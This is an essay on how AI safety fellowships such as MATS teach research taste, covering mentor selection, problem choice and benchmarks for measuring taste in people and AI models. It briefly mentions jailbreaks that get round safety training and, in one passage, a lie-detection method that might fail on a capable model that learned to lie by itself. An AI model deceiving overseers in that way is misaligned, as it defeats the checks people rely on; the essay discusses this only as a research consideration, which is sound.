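By winter 2023-24, 92% of the fellows who answered the final survey had met a research manager at least once. The median fellow thought the meetings had helped them accomplish 10% more and had given them 10 extra productive hours. In their comments, fellows mentioned planning, motivation, conflicts within teams and, in one case, lack of sleep. A few also said their manager pushed them to think about their theory of change or question their direction, which is closer to teaching taste. But 40% of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience.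 Managers may therefore have helped fellows develop taste mostly by giving mentors more time to teach it.

### Judgement, or one mentor's preferences?

In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, Roman Leventov (2023) argued that MATS, then called SERI MATS, relied too much on fellows absorbing good habits from their mentors, which he called "osmosis". He was mainly concerned with how researchers reason about evidence, method and strategy. Osmosis depends heavily on how well the mentor does this, which varies a lot. MATS fellows also have only months with their mentors, while university students have several years with their advisers. Leventov wanted MATS to teach this kind of reasoning directly, but in the previous cohort's seminar programme he found only one debate and one seminar on writing that came close.

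Ryan Kidd replied that mentorship was only one of three parts of the programme. The other two were seminars and workshops, including several on research strategy, and individual help for fellows from MATS staff. MATS planned more strategy workshops for the next cohort. Leventov answered that MATS seemed to be doing most of what he had suggested, although outsiders couldn't see it.

Kidd's reply shows that MATS didn't rely on osmosis alone, but not that direct teaching worked better. A year later, MATS ran seven weekly discussions on AI strategy, including one on how to prioritise safety research. The median fellow attended four, and more than half would have preferred fewer. Some found them too basic, and one said that as deadlines approached, it became hard to spare half a day for the reading and discussion. MATS decided to make later discussions opt-in.

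Imitation can be a problem even when the mentor is good. Suppose a fellow correctly predicts half of their mentor's choices in week one and 80% in week ten. Their score could have improved because they learned to look for alternative explanations, which will help them anywhere, or because they learned that the mentor dislikes small models and loves a particular kind of graph.

One of the laser laboratories passed on a preference of this sort. It gave others the equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossibly difficult to make. Another had filed them roughly to shape from templates, and a third had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. Harry Collins estimated that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

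Having several mentors helps fellows notice such preferences. If one mentor insists on large models and another gets good results from small ones, the fellow learns that model size is a choice. Collins and colleagues think that apprentices with more than one master learn that there are several ways to do a job and that nobody has all the expertise. Some MATS streams already work like this. In winter 2023-24, each mentor in a group based at New York University planned to lead separate projects and give feedback on the others.

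But mentors can share a mistake. Olah warns that researchers' taste depends heavily on the people around them, and suggests asking how the community's taste has been wrong in the last few years. During a research fad, a fellow could consult three mentors from the same community and get the same bad advice from all of them. When mentors disagree, the fellow knows that at least one is wrong but may not be able to tell which.

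Results can settle some of these disagreements. A fellow could record which experiment the mentor chose, what each of them expected and what happened. Occasionally, they could also run the experiment the mentor rejected, which takes much less work with coding agents. If the mentor's choices keep turning out to be more informative, they are worth imitating. If a rule makes no difference, like the precise electrodes, the fellow can drop it. This answers the objection fairly well for experimental taste, but much less well for strategic taste, because nobody will know during the fellowship whether the rejected project would have mattered more.

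Some researchers would avoid the problem by ignoring their mentors. In a comment that Olah collected, Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones, though he admitted that this could apply to his own advice. Olah advises PhD students whose interests differ from their adviser's to move, or to adopt the group's interests for a while and try to show good taste within them. The second option suits a fellowship, which lasts only a few months. A good mentor's preferences are also probably a better starting point than a beginner's.

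The fellow will still need to know later which of those preferences to keep, and knowing the mentor's reasons helps. Suppose a mentor rejects a project because current models can't do the task it depends on. A fellow who remembers this reason can return to the idea when a new model can do the task. Otherwise, they may go on rejecting it for years just because the mentor disliked it.

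## How are fellows matched with mentors, and who chooses the problem?

How much practice a fellow gets at choosing problems depends largely on their mentor. Some mentors have a project ready, while others expect the fellow to find one. Even when fellows can choose freely, other people have already narrowed their options, starting with the people who chose the mentors.

### Mentors come first

MATS selects its mentors before its fellows. For winter 2024-25, 87 researchers applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take about 80. According to *MATS mentor selection* (Filan and Kidd, 2025), twelve advisers from research non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants, and the median applicant got ratings from four of them. MATS generally accepted people who averaged at least 7 out of 10, then added some who scored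 between 5 and 7 to cover more kinds of research. The ratings also affected how many fellows each mentor got.

Filan and Kidd call this arrangement a "chain of trust". Advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select the specific project, with MATS overseeing each step. The early steps require a lot of strategic taste. In winter 2023-24, for example, MATS considered how much each prospective mentor's research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, and whether it might open up a new approach if the current ones failed. By the time a fellow compares two projects within a stream, more experienced people have already decided that the stream's research area is worth several months of someone's time.

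MATS also adjusts the mix of research areas. About half the talks at the winter 2023-24 symposium were on interpretability, and MATS decided to reduce the share of one large branch of it in the next cohort. In winter 2024-25, it again accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor. This looks reasonable now that Nanda's team has given up on full reverse-engineering, but the fellows didn't have to make the decision themselves.

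Competition among mentors has increased. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, according to a comment in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. This should raise the average quality of the problems that fellows see. We can't tell from the acceptance rate whether the mentors are good at teaching fellows to find such problems, although MATS uses fellows' ratings when deciding how many places to give a returning mentor.

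### How fellows and mentors find each other

For several years, people applied to individual MATS mentors, who each ran much of their own selection. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes the process for summer 2024. The first part of the form listed 18 mentors, ten of whom asked their own questions, which required answers of a few sentences to several hundred words.

Some mentors asked applicants very specific questions. In winter 2023-24, David Dalrymple asked for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, and why they liked it. Jessica Rumbelow asked what they could find out about a model's training data from its outputs alone. MATS let mentors select their own fellows because it thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. This makes sense if the aim is to get the project done, but it also means mentors choose fellows to fit research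 they have already planned.

Applicants could once apply with their own research proposal instead of applying under a mentor. MATS warned in an older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* that this route was likely to be more selective.

MATS first reviewed all applications centrally for its Summer 2026 cohort, according to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions data. Under the current process, mentors see only applicants who have passed the central stage. Mentors and applicants then rank each other, so an applicant's preferences count, but a match also requires a mentor who wants that applicant.

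*Stream–applicant matching*, from the same set of unsigned analyses, reports that 37% of the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026 joined their first-choice stream and 61% joined one of their top three. A further 17% joined a stream that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. If we exclude this group, 73% joined one of their top three.

These are good results, but applicants rank streams before working with anyone in them. A fellow can get their first choice of research area and then find that the mentor wants a different kind of fellow.

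### Too much direction, or too little

*Picking mentors for research programmes*, written by a fellow from the summer 2023 cohort, describes three kinds of mentor. Some want engineers to implement their experiments, some want research assistants to help develop their agenda, and others want nearly independent people who can find their own line of work in the mentor's area. The author's rough impression was that junior mentors tended to want collaborators, while senior ones wanted either someone to run experiments or someone who needed little direction.

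Some fellows in that cohort lost time at the start waiting for instructions from a mentor who expected them to find their own direction. Others seemed to have been given a project when they would have liked more say. The author's team had a mentor on another continent and wished they had realised sooner that they could treat the mentor more as a collaborator and less as a boss who needed reports.

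Survey comments from the following winter describe similar problems. One fellow's mentor knew what the project was at a high level but was otherwise little involved. The fellow thought this was great for intellectual freedom and exploration, but would have liked more help, and got it from another fellow and a research manager. Another fellow, mentioned earlier, didn't realise soon enough that their mentor wanted only code, which left too little room to think about direction. That fellow's second mentor was easier to get along with but gave too little help with direction, leaving it so open that the fellow was mostly working alone.

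A fellow with an absent mentor at least gets to choose the problem. They may learn within weeks that an experiment doesn't work, but nobody tells them that the question was dull. Because they get very little correction, they develop strategic taste slowly despite plenty of practice.

Applicants can avoid some of these mismatches by asking about them. MATS has told applicants that mentors vary in how much they influence the choice of project, and in whether they care more about outputs or the research process. *Picking mentors for research programmes* recommends writing to a mentor's former fellows with specific questions. Several mentors replied that they would answer such questions themselves, and one guessed that many mentors don't volunteer the information but would share it if asked.

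### Who picks the problem?

In winter 2023-24, MATS mentors most often "shaped" the fellow's project, while some assigned a topic or offered a list of possibilities. The summer 2026 stream descriptions show that how much mentors control the choice of project still varies a lot within MATS, and other programmes have their own arrangements.

| Programme or stream | Who suggests problems | How the choice is made |
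|---|---|---|
| MATS: cybersecurity benchmarks | Mentors | Mentors assign the direction, and fellows decide how to pursue it |
| MATS: an AI control stream | The mentor suggests several, and fellows can add their own | The fellow chooses |
| MATS: Alignment Research Center (ARC) | The mentor | Mentor and fellow decide together, based on ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences |
| MATS: Anthropic Stream and "megastream" | Many researchers, and fellows if they wish | Fellows try out projects for about a week and state preferences, then the stream assigns projects |
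| MATS: Nanda's stream | Applicants and fellows, with a list of suggestions from Nanda | Pairs choose a project for a two-week sprint, and the best pairs continue |
| LASR Labs | LASR Labs | Participants evaluate a handful of projects and state preferences, then LASR Labs forms teams |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Mentors | Fellows choose a project and shape it with the mentor |

An advantage of ARC's arrangement is that most fellows work on several projects, so they take part in choosing a problem several times, even if the mentor has a large say in each choice.

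The two shared MATS streams start with a pitch session. In the megastream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations present projects they would be excited to work on. Fellows have about a week to test the ones they like before submitting preferences, and they learn their project in the second week. According to MATS, whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its key milestones. A fellow who pitches their own idea therefore has to interest someone else in it.

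Mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program also pitch projects to fellows, and they do a lot of work on the proposals beforehand. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 93 of these proposals to test whether AI models can judge research ideas. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute wrote them. A typical proposal is about 700 words long and describes a project that one or two people could finish in four months with $15,000 of computing a month.

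Anthropic pitches only some of the proposals that researchers submit. Baig and colleagues report that the first round of selection ranked 74 proposals for the cohort that started in January 2026. Fellows choose from what remains after this filtering, which probably rules out the worst choices, so even a fellow who chose at random might end up with a decent project.

This is good for the research, but the fellow never sees the proposals that senior researchers turned down, which would be useful teaching material. A programme could give each fellow ten proposals, five that had survived the first round and five that hadn't, and ask them to guess which were which. Fellows could do this in an afternoon, and the organisers could then explain each rejection. As with Olah's rating exercise, fellows would learn only what senior researchers think, but they would hear from several at once.

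LASR Labs comes closest to teaching this kind of comparison directly. In the first week, participants evaluate possible projects written by other people and learn how each research agenda is supposed to be useful. LASR Labs explains that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, so choosing the question is a research decision and often the most important one. Participants spend twelve weeks on one of the projects, which may not have been their favourite.

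### Nanda's two-stage stream

Nanda leaves more of the choice of problem to fellows and looks at their work before deciding whom to keep. For the round that began in autumn 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent in a write-up. About 32 joined a five-week online exploration phase, and about eight of those continued to twelve weeks of research in Berkeley. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced the same format for the next round, with an exploration phase from 2 February to 6 March.

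The exploration phase has the same outline as Nanda's earlier training phase, with three weeks of preparation and then a two-week research sprint in pairs. During the preparation, participants can also try projects that last a few days. Nanda decides who continues based largely on their work in the sprint. In winter 2023-24, 10 of 30 participants went on to the research phase, and the successful pairs continued their sprint projects.

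Someone who does two small projects along the way will have worked on four problems before the research phase starts, including the one in their application. They will have had a say in choosing most of them and will know how each turned out. This gives them far more practice at choosing problems than picking one pitch in the first week would. A bad choice also uses up only a few days or two weeks, instead of the whole fellowship.

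Most participants don't reach the research phase. Of those who stopped after the exploration phase in summer 2025, five found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, one of Nanda's former fellows, now mentors at MATS and interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take on.

A two-week sprint can also teach the wrong lesson. The pairs who continue are those whose problems gave impressive results in that time, and some important problems won't. Participants also know who will judge the sprint and can read Nanda's list of suggested problems. They may learn to choose problems Nanda likes, which is a good start but not quite the same skill as choosing important ones.

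### A better paper or more practice?

A mentor's project is more likely to produce a paper than a beginner's because the mentor knows what other people have already tried, roughly how long the experiments will take, and what reviewers will object to. Nanda tells applicants that a supervisor's main role is to lend them research taste while helping them develop their own. Lending works well because taste takes a long time to acquire, but a mentor who has it may need only ten minutes to rule out a project that would have taken the fellow three weeks.

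Fellows have good reason to accept a problem chosen by their mentor. At the end of the winter 2023-24 programme, more than 60% of them considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. That share had fallen during the programme, whereas it had risen in the previous summer's cohort. MATS thought this suggested that the winter fellows had concentrated on a publishable project, while the summer fellows had changed direction repeatedly or done work they couldn't publish. If that is right, the summer cohort got more practice in choosing and dropping problems but had less publishable work to show employers.

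This is only MATS's interpretation of a change between two cohorts. Publication rates don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's fellows mostly choose from mentors' pitches, and Anthropic reports that more than 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. Nanda's fellows have much more say in the problem, and in 2025 Nanda reported that all the recent ones had published a paper at a top machine learning conference. The sprint probably explains a lot of this, because it removes weak projects, and the people who chose them, before the twelve weeks begin. Fellows may be able to choose their own problems and still publish if they can make their first few mistakes where less is at stake.

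Mentors have their own reasons to choose the problem themselves. Many want help with their research agenda, and they have more time to steer a project than to teach. Conmy tells applicants that fast execution is highly important and that a good sense of the next step is also valuable. But because he enjoys being closely involved, it is somewhat easier for him to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch. A fellow who joins such a stream because they already run experiments quickly will probably do well, but someone else may still be making most of the strategic decisions when they leave.

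The usual defence of letting mentors choose the problem is that beginners should see good choices before they make their own. This fits the apprenticeship model, in which the learner watches the whole task first, and some mentors have seen beginners choose badly. In the comments on *Picking mentors for research programmes*, one researcher argued that new researchers overvalue hard, ambitious projects. In their view, a good first project should teach useful things and contribute at least a little to the field, but otherwise be as easy as possible. For example, a fellow could replicate a published paper and analyse more carefully what happens as they change the model's architecture. The commenter thought many such projects would quickly make someone a world expert on a narrow subject.

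Another researcher replied that new graduate students at top computer science departments tend to make the opposite mistake and look for projects that are too straightforward, partly because they needed a paper to get in. But the researcher agreed that many early MATS fellows had been too ambitious. A third suggested a test that should help in both cases: a fellow should be able to explain the project, including why it matters and what would count as success, to anyone else at MATS in about three minutes. Someone else objected that good interpretability projects often need more background than fits in three minutes.

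The defence is convincing for a first project, as long as the fellow finds out why the mentor chose it. A mentor who assigns a topic shows the fellow one good problem, but not the alternatives or what was wrong with them, and the fellow can work on it for twelve weeks without needing to know. A pitch at least comes with reasons, and a session with many pitches lets the fellow compare them.

Fellows could get more from these sessions by recording predictions. Suppose a fellow hears 20 pitches and writes down the chance that each project will produce a clear result by the final symposium. If other fellows take on 12 of them, the fellow can check 12 predictions at the end instead of one. The fellow will have learned something about which kinds of project work, though it will be too early to know which of the 12 mattered.

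Choosing from a set of pitches is a middle option between an assigned project and total freedom. With good pitches and a week to test them, fellows can practise comparing problems and still have most of the fellowship left to write a paper. They get much less practice at coming up with a problem themselves, and they need a second project for that.

### Handing over the choice

MATS intends fellows to direct more of their own research over time. According to *Applying to MATS*, they revise their research plan during the programme and gradually refine their questions and methods.

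In winter 2023-24, 60 of the 100 points for the research plan were for the fellow's account of the risk and their theory of change, and 40 were for what they would do. A fellow on an assigned project therefore had to work out why it was worth doing, which they might otherwise have left to the mentor. But by the time the plan was due, they had already spent about five weeks on the project and had a strong incentive to conclude that it was a good one.

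The plan was more useful for preparing later research. MATS designed it partly to help fellows write grant proposals, and many reused parts of it when they applied for money to continue their work in the extension phase, where they had to persuade an outside funder that the next few months of research were worth paying for.

But fellows usually spend much of the extension finishing their original project. MATS expected its winter 2023-24 fellows to use the extension to turn their existing projects into publications and plan their careers. Nanda's fellows also use it to finish their paper, and some publish a second. If the first paper takes another three months, a six-month extension leaves three months for a new problem, about as long as the original programme. A twelve-month extension leaves nine months, which is enough to choose a problem, find that it was a mistake and choose another.

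Fellows also have to apply for the extension, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80% of applicants. In winter 2023-24, it based the decision on the mentor's endorsement, the grade for the research plan and whether the fellow had secured independent funding. A fellow who wants the freedom of the extension therefore has a reason to avoid risks until then. They can drop the mentor's idea in week three to pursue their own, but if theirs fails, they may have less to show when the mentor decides whether to endorse them.

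In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a further step, the MATS Residency, which supports researchers for 6 to 24 months, depending on the track, while they pursue an ambitious research agenda of their own. A resident with two years can choose a direction, publish early results and see whether anyone else builds on them. A twelve-week fellowship is too short for that, even if the fellow can choose any problem on the first day.

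## Can research taste be measured well enough to tell whether it was taught?

If a fellowship improves people's judgement, tests at the start and end should show it. MATS already tests some applicants for research taste, but only to decide whom to admit. Fellows' ratings of their own judgement depend on the kind of confidence that Kahneman and Klein distrust. A proper test needs an answer key, and it isn't obvious where the right answers should come from for research taste.

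Most recent attempts to measure taste come from people who want to know how good AI models are at research. They also had to measure how well experienced researchers do, so that they could interpret the models' scores.

### How often do experienced researchers agree?

Baig and colleagues built their TASTE benchmark from the 93 project proposals they had collected from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They used these to prepare 45 research questions and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three new proposals of about 280 words for each question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then evaluated the 135 proposals, with four researchers judging each one.

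The researchers gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the idea could have come from a full-time researcher who mentors fellows, a 3 meant a fellow might have pitched it over lunch, and a 1 meant it was typical of a language model. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores.

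Baig and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges prefer the same item. They compared each researcher with the two others who had judged the same proposals but hadn't joined that researcher's discussion. The researchers agreed with these two 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% overall afterwards, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

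Strongly confident judgements made before the discussion reached only 59%, and averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversation itself seems to have helped. But the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, and talking may also have changed which judgements people felt sure about.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points more than the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other experienced researchers agree with the answer key 77% of the time. They also report 83% agreement, but only for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement is about 70% without the four proposals that appear most often. One of the ten researchers supplied around 40% of the answer key.

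Even the 77% figure comes from the easier decisions, where an expert felt sure and saw a wide gap in quality. A fellow choosing between two respectable projects will often have to judge a smaller gap.

### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had another model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share | What might reduce it |
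|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Experience, or an experiment |
| Different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Discussion, but no experiment can settle it |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | More careful reading |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Knowledge of the field |
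| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer proposals |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other reasons | 19% | |

More than a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or uncertainty about the question, which have little to do with taste. Gaps in knowledge caused 9% of the disagreements, and a fellowship could probably reduce these fastest.

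The two largest causes are closer to what people mean by taste. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because she thought it was a simple first step that other work could build on. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and cited research that made him prefer another idea, and their rankings hardly changed.

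An experiment can sometimes settle a disagreement about what results a technique will produce, but not one about how much novelty should count. A fellow who learns to weigh novelty the way their mentor does has adopted the mentor's view and may not have become any more skilled.

### What is one mentor's approval worth?

A fellow who learned to predict one of the TASTE researchers perfectly would still match another researcher only about 53% of the time on the unfiltered proposals, before any discussion. So a mentor's report that a fellow now makes the right choices may mean only that the fellow agrees with the mentor.

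Experts can have some judgement even if they often disagree. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently has an 80% chance of picking it, two experts will both be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%. They'll therefore agree on 68% of pairs, which is also the figure for confident judgements after discussion. Under the same assumptions, 53% agreement would mean that each expert is right about 62% of the time.

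Under these assumptions, a majority of three experts who are each right 80% of the time will be right about 90% of the time. A programme grading fellows' choices should therefore use several judges and leave out the fellow's own mentor, although more judges won't correct a mistake they all share.

TASTE may also understate how well mentors would agree. One reader of the paper calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Some also judged work outside their own area. Mentors who think for hours about projects in one subfield may agree more often. On the other hand, several of the researchers had come through fellowships such as MATS, and at least one had only six months of experience, so "expert" overstates the experience of some of them.

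In a separate comparison, without discussions or confidence ratings, researchers chose between paraphrased human proposals and ones from Baig and colleagues' AI system. They preferred the human proposals about half the time. Baig and colleagues think this result was mostly noise, because the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time. Full-time researchers had written the human proposals, so a test this noisy would probably fail to detect what a fellow had learned in three months.

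### Scoring experiments by their results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures only experimental taste, and it scores outcomes instead of relying on expert opinion. Each of its eight tasks sets a problem in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, and gives every solution a numerical score.

The person or model taking the test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, writes the code and runs the experiments, so better programmers have little advantage. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful graphics processor, and last up to 120 hours.

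Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

The main measure is a compute multiplier, which compares how much computing two researchers need to reach the same score. If the best expert finishes with a score of 80 after using all 40 hours, and a model first reaches 80 after 16 hours, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5. If the model instead uses all 40 hours and finishes with 60, which the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn then average the multipliers across runs and tasks.

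Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it matched the best expert attempts with less than half the compute. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

A high TasteVal score doesn't require every habit a mentor would want to teach. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied from run to run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts' caution raises a TasteVal score only when it leads to a better final result, but in ordinary research it also keeps false claims out of papers.

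The tasks also come with a clear measure of progress, which fellows often have to invent for themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The human experts never tried this harder version, so we don't know how much worse they would have done.

TasteVal would be an expensive way to test fellows. A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, nearly all of it for the expert's time at $119 an hour, which implies more than 70 hours of work. Testing every fellow twice would require much smaller tasks.

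### Good experiments, poor choices

AI models do much worse on TASTE. Baig and colleagues tested 19 of them in August 2026. The best, Fable 5, agreed with the answer key on 60% of pairs, and the worst agreed on 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking means little. Guessing could explain every score except Fable 5's, which was only narrowly better than chance.

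Opus 5 performed about as well as the best human experts on those four TasteVal tasks when the scoring was visible, but scored 51% on TASTE.

The feedback argument would explain this well. A model can get a score for an experiment within hours, and its developers can train it on many such scores. In a discussion of their benchmark, Baig and colleagues expected developers to build tests of taste wherever results are easy to verify, and then train models to do well on them. They were unsure how well taste learned this way would carry over to problems where results are hard to verify.

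But the models' low scores on TASTE have other possible causes. Models were told to judge each proposal's quality, but they often judged how well it answered the research question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. Models also had no partner to talk to, and Baig and colleagues accepted, in reply to a reader, that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

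The researchers could also have been wrong. Baig and colleagues asked models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' preferences closely followed their importance ratings. The researchers' choices, which serve as the answer key, had little to do with those ratings and more closely followed the models' novelty ratings. Either the models are bad at judging importance, or the researchers gave novelty too much weight. TASTE can't distinguish these cases, because the model loses points for disagreeing either way.

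A third benchmark helps by using outcomes to judge decisions. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, collected records of AI agents working on software and machine learning tasks. They looked for points where two attempts at a task took different directions and one turned out better, or where an agent abandoned one direction for another that worked. They then showed models the work up to that point and asked which direction to take. The benchmark has 502 of these questions, 112 of them from AI research tasks.

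Two people reviewed 100 of the questions. Once they had seen what happened, 98.8% of their clear preferences agreed with the answer key. The researchers on TASTE, who had no results to see, began with 53% agreement. The tasks are quite different, and Pan and colleagues had already removed questions with ambiguous answers, but the comparison suggests that it is much easier to agree about a decision once its results are known.

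The best model answered 59.7% of the questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better direction again when the options were reversed, so guessing would score 25%. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21.0% when it took a good deal of further work to show which direction was better. Giving two of the models more time to reason didn't help.

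These models can't have done badly just because human experts disagreed, since outcomes determined the correct answers. So the weakness on slow decisions is probably at least partly real. But each decision succeeded or failed within a single task, and it takes much longer to find out whether an alignment project mattered.

Agents also struggle when they have to manage a whole project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by a team centred on Princeton, describes giving agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to work on them. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never changed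 course much after that. The test covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

Skills may not divide up in people the same way they do in models. But the results are a good reason to test experimental and strategic taste separately, because a fellow could improve a lot at one but not the other, and an overall score wouldn't show the difference.

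### Agreement, outcomes or citations?

A test of research taste could score people's judgements against what experts agree on, how the research turned out, or how influential it became. In alignment, each of these standards can reward bad judgement, for reasons that *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as checking a mathematical proof, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people can still judge some of them well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues place the choice of research directions among the fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. They are mainly worried about AI agents doing alignment research,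 but they expect people to make undetected errors of this kind too.

**Expert agreement** is the easiest measure to use because a programme can ask experts today, but it can't detect a mistake that all the experts make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. If leading physicists had marked a test of research taste in 1880, a student could have gained points by proposing another good way to study the aether. Alignment researchers often share assumptions and methods, so an interpretability fellow at the height of a fad could likewise score well by proposing another good way to pursue it.

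**Realised outcomes** eventually corrected the physicists, because experiments kept contradicting them. Alignment researchers have fewer chances to be corrected this way because they can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. They measure something else instead, such as how often a method detects lies in a weaker model that they trained to lie. A fellow who raises the detection rate from 70% to 90% has shown experimental taste, but the method may still fail on a more capable model that learned to lie by itself. A programme that scored fellows only on such results would favour people who choose problems where progress is easy to measure.

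**Citations** and other signs of influence at least provide some information about a whole project. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025), for example, measures taste by how quickly papers gather citations. But Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that citations also reflect a laboratory's visibility, the prestige of a journal or conference and the authors' connections, and can take years to arrive. These problems are worse for fellows, whose papers often carry a well-known mentor's name. In alignment, a paper could also gather hundreds of citations because it helps people build more capable models, while doing little for safety.

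Trehan and Chopra tried another answer key, the future work that a paper's own authors recommend. They showed ten people a project's results with two next steps, one from its authors and one from a similar paper. The participants picked the authors' suggestion 61.1% of the time. However, always picking the option with wording more similar to the project description would have scored about 80% on the full set of questions. Anyone who designs a test for fellows should check that such a rule doesn't score well on it.

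Outcomes are clearly the best of these measures for experimental taste, because they arrive quickly and can show that a mentor was wrong. For strategic taste, an expert panel is probably the only practical measure during a fellowship. A programme could keep the fellows' answers and mark them again several years later, when some of the projects have succeeded or failed.

### How many judgements would a test need?

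Suppose a programme gives fellows pairs of research proposals and compares their choices with an expert's. At the start they match the expert on 55% of pairs, and at the end on 65%. The programme wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a change when there isn't one. If all the judgements are independent, the number needed each time is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 370.

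The 1.96 comes from the 5% in the previous paragraph, and the 0.84 comes from the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much the answers vary by chance, and 0.10 is the rise.

The TASTE researchers took about 12 minutes to judge a pair. At that pace, one fellow would need 74 hours to judge 370 pairs, and doing so at both the start and the end of the fellowship would take almost four weeks of work. A cohort of 80 could manage it easily, because each fellow would judge only five pairs, which would take an hour at the start and an hour at the end.

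The programme would then know whether its fellows had improved on average, but not which ones. If a fellow spent a day on 40 pairs before the programme and a day on 40 afterwards, the change in their score would have a margin of error of about 21 points. A fellow who had improved by 10 points could easily appear to have got worse.

The judgements also have to be close to independent. If all 80 fellows saw the same five pairs, one strange proposal could shift the whole average, so the programme should spread several hundred pairs across the cohort. Half the fellows could judge one set of pairs at the start and another at the end, while the rest judge them in the opposite order, so that an easier second set isn't mistaken for progress.

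A noisy answer key hides part of any improvement, so the test has to be much larger. Suppose, as before, that each pair contains a better proposal, and that fellows go from picking it 58% of the time to 75%, a large improvement.

| How often experts agree with each other | Fellows' score before and after | Judgements needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (TASTE before discussion) | 52% → 56% | About 2,300 |
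| 68% (confident, after discussion) | 55% → 65% | About 370 |
| 77% (TASTE benchmark pairs) | 56% → 68% | About 240 |
| 100% (outcome already known) | 58% → 75% | About 120 |

So the rise from 55% to 65% in the first calculation could represent a real improvement of about 17 points. If the programme asked each expert for a quick opinion, it would need more than six times as many judgements to detect the same improvement. It could save some effort by using only the pairs that experts find clear, but it would learn less about how fellows handle close decisions.

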